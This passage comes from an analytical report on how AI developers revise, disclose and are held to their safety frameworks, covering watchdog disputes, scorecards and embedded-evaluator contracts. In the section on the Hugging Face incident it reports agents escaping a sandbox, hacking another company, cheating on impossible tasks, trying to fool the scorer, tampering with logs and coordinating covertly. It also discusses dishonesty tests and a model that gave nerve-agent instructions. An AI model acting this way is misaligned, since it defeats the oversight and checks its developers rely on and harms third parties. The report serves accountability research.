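| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI trial version to version 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
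| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

These rates leave out xAI because it publishes no account of its changes to compare with the text. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to about 71%.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure makes the revisions look worse than they were because it excludes 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to about 48%. However, new commitments don't necessarily make up for lost ones, and a framework can grow overall while many of its older commitments become weaker.

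Developers were also less clear about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The contrast was sharpest in DeepMind's versions 3.0 and 3.1, where the company did not fully announce any weakening. Version 3.0 had 17 weakenings, but when Google DeepMind (2025) announced it, the company said it was "strengthening our risk assessment processes".

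One of those weakenings was to a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old version covered a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new version requires that the model "has been used" this way and that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind said only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

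Zhu emphasises that the revision removed the number, but removing "can" may matter more. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold once it was able to accelerate research this much, whereas the new wording requires that somebody has already used it to do so.

OpenAI also weakened a commitment to outsiders without mentioning the change in its list. In the trial version of its framework, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The next version has only a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the matter to OpenAI's discretion.

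Anthropic loosened its promise to pause sixteen months before openly withdrawing it. In October 2024, version 2.0 of its policy replaced the original wording with a statement that if Anthropic could not put the next level of safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. The weakening was only partial, since interim measures had to give the same level of assurance and the policy still required a pause in training in some cases.

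### How reliable are the figures?

Zhu is the study's only author, and nobody else coded the changes by hand. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the others. More Claude models ran the later reliability checks, so their agreement may partly reflect shared tendencies. Anthropic makes Claude, and 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the main rates came from its revisions. Zhu published the data and the coding instructions, so human coders could check for any resulting bias.

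The models agreed closely on which changes were material, but much less on whether a developer had announced them. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. When two more Claude models coded a sample of changes, their agreement with Zhu's codes for announcement was 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

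This changes the strict rate only modestly. On the sample, it is 52% and 55% according to the two models, compared with 58% according to Zhu. The lenient rate is less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows and moved many changes from silent to partly announced.

The rate also depends on what is counted, because splitting one promise into three can turn one silent change into three. When Zhu counted changed sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, the strict rate was 49%. Developers probably fail to clearly report about half of their changes, and perhaps two thirds.

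The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is less certain. It almost disappears on the lenient measure, at 33% against 30%. Developers were about as likely to omit a strengthening entirely as a weakening. The difference was in how clearly they described the changes they did mention, which is the distinction the coders agreed on least. There were also only 54 strengthenings to compare, and only two in OpenAI's revision.

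For the same reason, the gap is weak evidence of motive. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. People who write a changelog may describe a revision theme by theme, as they understood it, and overlook individual promises. Or an organisation may present its rules to outsiders more favourably than it applies them, and so would be expected to say less about loosening them. Zhu thinks the gap fits the second explanation better, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. Staff may be more enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on. Anyone who had kept the old text could also have seen all of these changes by comparing it with the new one.

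Eight pairs from six developers are too few to show which kind of account works best. Narrative accounts had a strict rate of 70% and lists 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu suggests that the number of items matters more than the form, noting that Microsoft's six items left 86% of its changes silent while OpenAI's twelve left 57%. But OpenAI also made twice as many changes, so both companies published one item for every 3.5 changes, and the number of items can't explain much of the difference between them.

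Zhu also didn't compare AI frameworks with other regulated documents. A reader of a bank's revised risk policy might find it just as hard to tell what changed. That would make AI developers less unusual, but it wouldn't help anyone trying to hold them to a promise.

### Listing every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and do so in a form readers can check against the text. Californian and European rules already require developers to explain revisions, but a company can satisfy those rules with a general description.

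Zhu seems too generous in saying that a redline would meet the proposed duty "mechanically". To test what redlines add, Zhu traced Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline contained 15 blocks of edits. Six were editorial, and the other nine made five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries alone left two of the five at least partly unexplained, so the redline helped. But it did not separate the important edits from the trivial ones, and Anthropic published nothing that showed the direction of two of the changes. Redlines are also much less useful when a developer rewrites the whole document, as OpenAI said in August it was doing with its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios.

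A list showing whether each change strengthened or weakened the policy would fill these gaps, and a redline would let readers check that the list was complete. The developer would still decide which changes were material, and outsiders might disagree. Anthropic described version 3.1 as making two minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance. Zhu counted four weakened commitments and one new one.

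A similar disagreement arose over OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and is separate from its safety framework. OpenAI described the removal of sections such as "Love humanity" as "deleting style guidance". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that these sections were more than matters of style. He could make that argument because he worked from a comparison of the old and new texts, which let him check OpenAI's description against the deleted words.

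Anthropic already does something close to this for the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording of goals that Anthropic has completed, changed or retired, with dates and reasons. In May, for instance, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of a security project from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it had decided to put the resources into other security work.

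The archive also lets readers question how Anthropic describes its revisions. One goal was to update the public version of Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July Anthropic changed this to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the new text, and called the change a clarification. Readers can compare the two wordings and see that the 90 days may now start later. But Anthropic has not published a comparable record of the 86 changes it made to its commitments in version 3.0.

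## What happens when critics say a company has broken or weakened its norms?

The easiest way to challenge a company is to complain in public. A critic compares what the company promised with what it did, asks for an explanation, publishes the result and waits for a response. The Midas Project does this regularly. Its Watchtower dashboard records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Disputes with OpenAI, Google and xAI show how differently companies respond.

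### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars it from releasing a model rated High until it has put safeguards in place, as Fortune (2026) noted when GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI had applied the rating as a precaution, and wrote in the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards". The dispute is about which safeguards those were.

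OpenAI did add some safeguards. Its developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Automated monitors also look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. These measures protect against customers who misuse the model. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had left out safeguards against a model that deceives its own developers. By the group's account, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

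OpenAI's defence depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and some outside evidence suggests that the model did lack it. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model completed none of the simulated multi-stage attacks it was tested on from start to finish. It could often find a plausible way in, but it lost track of what it was doing between stages and failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. It did much better on short, self-contained tasks, scoring 86% on network security.

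However, OpenAI had advertised the model in the system card as able to "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a model might write software for hours and still fail at a complicated attack. But whether such a model has "long-range autonomy" depends on what OpenAI means by the term.

Irregular's results also don't show what the rule means. OpenAI called the rule ambiguous, but Zvi Mowshowitz, Steven Adler and Nathan Calvin concluded that it was not. OpenAI's reading prevailed anyway, because OpenAI applies the framework.

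The complaint does not seem to have changed the rule. OpenAI was still applying the same text almost seven months later, and when it announced a rewrite in August, it linked the rewrite to more recent events.

### Google and the updated Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models for difficult reasoning problems. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version to subscribers on its Ultra plan. Google also let researchers and companies apply to use the mode through its developer interface for the first time, according to IT Brief UK. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

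Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for Deep Think. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Google DeepMind had published a report on Gemini 3 Pro under its framework. When the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

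Both answers may be true, but it is unclear why Google needed more evaluations if the old ones covered the update. If it ran more because the update might matter, then the old ones were not enough.

A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety documentation in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which would mean customers used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous model. The timing is suggestive, but it is the main evidence for the suspicion.

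The jump in the benchmark score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it could come from a reasoning mode usually using more computing power on each question than the standard model does. This would not necessarily excuse Google, because the commitment, as the Midas Project quotes it, covers any material increase in performance, whatever the cause.

Other releases show that a company can assess a reasoning mode separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) did this for an earlier version of the same feature. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode that Meta compares to "deep think" modes, and Meta concluded that the extra reasoning did not move the model into a different risk category. A similar document for Google's update might have ended the argument about it.

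It is still unclear whether Google broke its promise. It committed to run evaluations and says it ran some, but critics can't check what they tested or whether they were adequate without seeing them. Google published a new version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, but it may well have planned that revision regardless of the criticism.

Google had faced a similar complaint in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public that March and published a model card about three weeks later. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. Parliamentarians can attract more attention than a small watchdog, but a letter gives them no more power to make a company disclose its test results.

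### xAI and the limit on dishonest answers

xAI's promise was much easier to check because it contained a number. xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February of that year, said it would apply to future models "not currently in development", and promised an update within three months. Dataconomy (2025) reported in May that xAI had missed its deadline. The finished version came out on 20 August, and in it xAI (2025) set a condition for deploying a model, "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

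MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester asks the model about a fact in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact neutrally to find out what it believes. The AI Lab Watch blog quotes one example in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a possible visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes as the marketing assistant and no when asked neutrally, it has lied. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

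Six days after the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI's larger Grok 4 had scored 43%. xAI wrote that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", because the model was for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

This explanation has two problems. xAI made no exception for coding models when it set the limit. xAI also wrote in the same model card that Grok Code Fast 1 "can be used as a general-purpose chat model", which is why it ran most of its usual safety tests. The Midas Project adds that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as a coding agent than in conversation, because an agent can act on its own.

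xAI called the limit its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", and it is hard to see what that means if xAI can deploy a model that exceeds the limit by more than 20 points. The framework does begin by describing thresholds that the company "may utilize", so an exceptionally generous reader could take the whole document as a list of options.

The limit was the rule most clearly broken in these disputes, but the AI Lab Watch post, one of the main criticisms of that breach, also treats the limit itself as almost worthless. MASK tests whether a model will lie to please whoever instructs it, which has little to do with whether it secretly pursues goals of its own. A model with such goals might behave honestly in tests so that the company would trust it. Even as a standard of honesty, the limit was lax, because evasive answers and refusals don't count as lies. Grok 2, for instance,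 lied on 63% of questions and was honest on only 14%.

A week after criticising the framework, the blogger wrote that xAI hadn't replied. But xAI (2025) repeated the limit word for word in a new framework that December, still with no exception for coding models. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reported a lower rate of 27%, although xAI had used a modified version of MASK without explaining the changes.

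In June, xAI (2026) replaced this limit with a general standard of acceptable risk. There are decent arguments for the change, given how little MASK measures. But a rate of 71.9% would no longer be a breach by itself. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they can avoid accusations by making their promises vague rather than precise.

### What the public route gives a critic

Anyone can use the public route, which is its main advantage. The Midas Project did not have to show that OpenAI or Google had harmed it, and the critic of xAI needed only a blog.

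How much critics could establish depended on what the companies had published. In xAI's case, both the limit and the result were public. Critics of OpenAI could read the rule but had no good measure of autonomy, and critics of Google didn't know for certain which model they were arguing about. Critics can sometimes fill such gaps by testing the product. The AI Lab Watch blogger asked Grok 4 for a procedure to make the nerve agent sarin after xAI claimed to have safeguards against such requests, and the model complied. A week later it refused. It is unclear whether xAI was responding to anyone, but the test showed how the model actually behaved, which no framework could have done.

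Nobody outside the companies decided any of these disputes. None of the companies had to answer its critics, though OpenAI gave a reasoned answer and Google replied twice. xAI's only explanation was already in the model card before the critics responded. None of the complaints led to a remedy that outsiders could see.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses accountability by three conditions taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders must be able to observe what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Public criticism can help with observation. It can also embarrass a company into justifying itself, but the company can choose not to, as xAI apparently did. Criticism can impose no consequence beyond embarrassment, so it works best on companies that care about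 being embarrassed.

### When criticism has worked

Companies do sometimes correct themselves. Anthropic clarified an ambiguous threshold within five weeks of publishing it, after readers commented. OpenAI left wording that it had itself called ambiguous in place for months. Anthropic's readers were asking what a rule would mean in future, but critics said OpenAI had just broken the rule it would have been clarifying, so an admission would have done OpenAI more harm.

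OpenAI made a larger correction in 2024, over its treatment of departing staff. It had asked them to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and press reports revealed that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then told current and former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and it changed its documents. The company was responding to its own workforce as well as the press, and people who had received the agreements could confirm the terms.

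xAI is a more doubtful success. Critics complained in May 2025 that its framework was late, and it published one in August. They may have hurried it along. But what they got was the document with the MASK limit, which xAI exceeded within a week. It's fairly easy to shame a company into publishing a framework, and harder to shame it into publishing a good one or delaying a product.

These cases are too few to support a firm rule. Still, the successes involved corrections that were easy for the company to make or that its own staff wanted. This is consistent with an argument in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. None of the corrections required a company to hold back a model it wanted to release.

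### Scoring every company at once

A complaint about one company can look like a grudge, and it doesn't show how the company compares with its rivals. Scorecards are meant to solve this by applying the same criteria to every company. Three recent scorecards measure different things.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses companies' conduct against the eight White House commitments of 2023. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. It then looks for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met each indicator, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16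 scored zero.

A zero here means the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its commitment, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some commitments may also not have applied to every signatory. The first seven companies limited theirs to models more powerful than any then available, and a few of the 16 hardly develop models at all. Apple signed in July 2024 and so had only five months to produce evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties and recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence that a company had met them.

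*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades what companies promise in their safety frameworks against 65 criteria, which the nonprofit SaferAI drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Most developers, for example, had no dedicated executive in charge of risk.

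These percentages are low partly because the criteria draw on practices that other industries developed over decades. SaferAI's researchers, who also helped write the risk management scheme behind the criteria, accept that a young industry will naturally fall short of them. The comparison between companies is probably more informative than the absolute scores. The scores don't measure whether companies keep their promises, so a company that scored 34% could be keeping all of them while one with an excellent framework ignores it.

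The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a combination of their promises, their conduct and many other factors. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence for 37 indicators in six areas, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection, and seven outside experts awarded the grades.

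| Scorecard | What it grades | Main evidence | Best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether 16 companies kept their White House commitments | Companies' own publications to December 2024 | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | What twelve companies promise | Text of the frameworks | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | General safety practice at nine companies | Public material to June 2026 and a company survey | Anthropic C+, Mistral F |

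OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C in the index. xAI fell from fourth in the previous edition to seventh, with an F. One criticism of xAI was that it had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which fairly describes what happened with Grok Code Fast 1.

The institute chose the graders and says it looked for experts without conflicts of interest. Several are eminent researchers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Another grader, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin had sided against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The graders' views on AI risk don't make them bad judges of it, but a panel with different views might have given different grades.

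The design leaves much to the panel's judgment. Graders decide how to weigh the indicators within each area, and not all of them grade every area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of a B and a D. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are also a little self-serving. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to do either.

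Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers add the safety controls. The objection has some merit for safeguards that a customer can install, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no safety framework, for which it also lost marks.

Some signs suggest that companies pay attention. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and five of the nine companies completed it, though hardly any were interested at first. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. But Tegmark has an interest in saying the index works, Meta also had new laws to comply with, and xAI stopped answering the survey after taking part in every earlier edition.

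None of these scorecards could have settled the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex or Deep Think. Scores are useful for finding which practices are rare and which companies are falling behind, but a critic still has to compare a particular promise with the evidence to show that a company broke it.

### Asking for different norms

Some critics want a company to promise more, whether or not it has kept its existing promises. The index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. The index's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse this change.

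Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, supports the company's case for dropping its old promise. He wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as the Midas Project reports. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Even so, his account means that critics who want the promise back also need a way to stop the company from testing its models leniently to avoid breaking it.

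By the summer of 2026 the companies were making a different promise. Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. No company committed to going first. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these promises depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

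Wanting competitors to stop as well is reasonable, for the reasons Anthropic gave when it dropped its own commitment. But a company gives up very little by making this kind of offer while no such agreement exists, and critics have almost nothing to hold it to. The institute points out that the companies also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

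## What can outside evaluators examine and publish once a company lets them in?

A company holds most of the evidence about whether it kept its safety rules, including test results, logs, training records and what its staff remember. Google's critics, for example, couldn't establish which model was behind its updated Deep Think, though someone at Google presumably knew. Outsiders usually need the company's agreement to get such evidence, and that agreement also determines what they can make public.

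### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that the agents began trying to escape in May and had reached the internet by May 26. An internal team noticed, but the test continued. The agents later used exposed credentials and security flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems and download private code. An unreleased model did most of this, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

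OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on 26 August and covers a single week in 91 pages. OpenAI released its own 38-page report at the same time, covering the full two months of the incident.

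The researchers explained what the agents had been trying to do. OpenAI had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the report in a post of the same name, wrote that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents wrongly believed the system would fail them for cheating. They exchanged techniques on a covert message board, where some urged others to sacrifice themselves to get information for the group.

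These findings matter for safety frameworks because a company needs different safeguards against agents that hide evidence from a scoring system than against a customer who wants to hack someone. OpenAI's critics could not have worked out which of these was the cause from the damage to Hugging Face.

OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, starting on 29 July, and let them read the agents' logs only in its offices. It then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Cotra said that on the final day they learned about the complex way the agents organised themselves. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the researchers would have published a much poorer account, even with freedom to write what they liked.

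OpenAI also confined the investigation to 7–13 July. Outside that week, the agents had gained access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers and exposed some of its internal data to the public internet. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought these events were probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Readers on the forum LessWrong noted that the researchers were also limited to a list of seven questions and couldn't run the model mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own staff too.

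The researchers had more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts, so they used AI for much of the reading. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers caught that mistake, but they couldn't check everything by hand.

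### The promises of September

Three weeks after the report, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let in embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a developer with access to internal systems, under agreed terms on publication. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". The White House Accord, signed later that month, doesn't specify how its independent evaluations should work.

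The companies then had to turn these phrases into contracts. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

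Companies reasonably fear leaks, but information that would help a rival can also be evidence of danger. For example, a training method might be valuable to competitors and also explain why a model learned to deceive.

Evaluators set out their minimum terms in a public letter that more than 200 researchers signed. They wanted control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR added that developers should allow private interviews with staff and disclose redactions and limits on access.

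### Two sets of terms

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture (how a model is built). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to a TechCrunch report cited in UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

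Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR has the top one. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, but they may challenge the redactions in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in the bottom tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more freedom after its current review. Anthropic argues that it needs to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. This is understandable, but it means that an evaluator has to please Anthropic to some extent before it is free to criticise the company.

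OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length, and they differ a great deal:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations also intend a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed its scope.
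- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms of the four, so much of the comparison below concerns Apollo.

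| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A specific task for each assessor |
| Duration | No end date reported | Apollo four months, Transluce six weeks, no length reported for METR or Goodfire |
| Access to staff | Staff encouraged to share information freely | Apollo and Transluce can speak to staff OpenAI has approved, and assessors can ask for others |
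| Internal messages | Access to internal tools, with no specific term on messages reported | No access to Slack, the company's messaging system |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them only in narrowly defined categories | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Objecting to a redaction | METR can dispute it publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
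| Using what employees say | No special rule reported | Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent evidence |
| Settling disputes | No outside arbiter reported | No outside arbiter reported |
| Payment | METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but has accepted free access and computing | The same for METR, with no fees reported for the others. OpenAI supplies computing to Apollo and Transluce |
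| Cooling-off period | None reported | None reported |

A cooling-off period would stop an evaluator from taking a job at the company, or at a rival, for some time after the evaluation. Without one, evaluators may be assessing a company they hope to join. But a long one could make it harder to recruit evaluators, since few other employers need the same skills.

Both agreements give the evaluator a valuable right to tell readers that a redaction matters. If OpenAI removed the evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions, Apollo could tell readers that they can no longer check that conclusion. But no independent party decides whether the redaction was justified, so readers would have to choose between Apollo's word and OpenAI's without seeing the evidence.

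The attestation rule is more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI's monitoring failed for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if it finds the gap in the logs itself or OpenAI formally confirms the statement. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, since one engineer may have misunderstood what happened. It also gives OpenAI the most control over information that only its staff know, because an evaluator has no other way to get it.

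The rule on contacting staff makes this worse. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report something embarrassing would probably hesitate.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

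Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that OpenAI's own employees can use Slack and talk to colleagues without prior approval. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company dismissed him, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team, and that it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these criticisms largely rest on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

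OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It developed the procedures with input from the assessors and says the procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to the tools and models "most important for assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims".

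These are decent reasons to start small, but they don't make the access employee-like. Employees don't normally need permission to speak to each other. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and many of the same risks, but gave METR broader access a month earlier. OpenAI could more accurately have described the November agreements as a first step towards Altman's promise.

Mowshowitz makes a further criticism, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers this the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Apollo, for instance, will test four claims:

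1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

All four questions are about the models and OpenAI's ability to monitor them. Apollo could answer them all without learning whether OpenAI had put in place the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is what the Midas Project wanted to know in February.

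Assessors have good reason to examine the models first. A company can follow a weak framework perfectly and still build something dangerous, and evidence that a model has tried to deceive its developers would be more urgent than a missing document. The assessors may also find evidence of a breach while looking for something else. But the public has few other ways to find out whether a company kept its promises, and OpenAI could have asked one of the four assessors to check. Transluce may come closest to doing this. It and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

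Anthropic's agreement is better in this respect because it lets METR publish assessments of both the company's practices and its models. METR should therefore be able to say whether Anthropic followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, although it does not have to address every commitment in the policy.

Evaluators generally want more access but think the existing work is worthwhile. METR proposed in October that outsiders should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed, but METR accepted the work anyway. It can reasonably expect to learn something from studying even one large training run, and a successful assessment may help it negotiate for more access.

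### Losing independence without censorship

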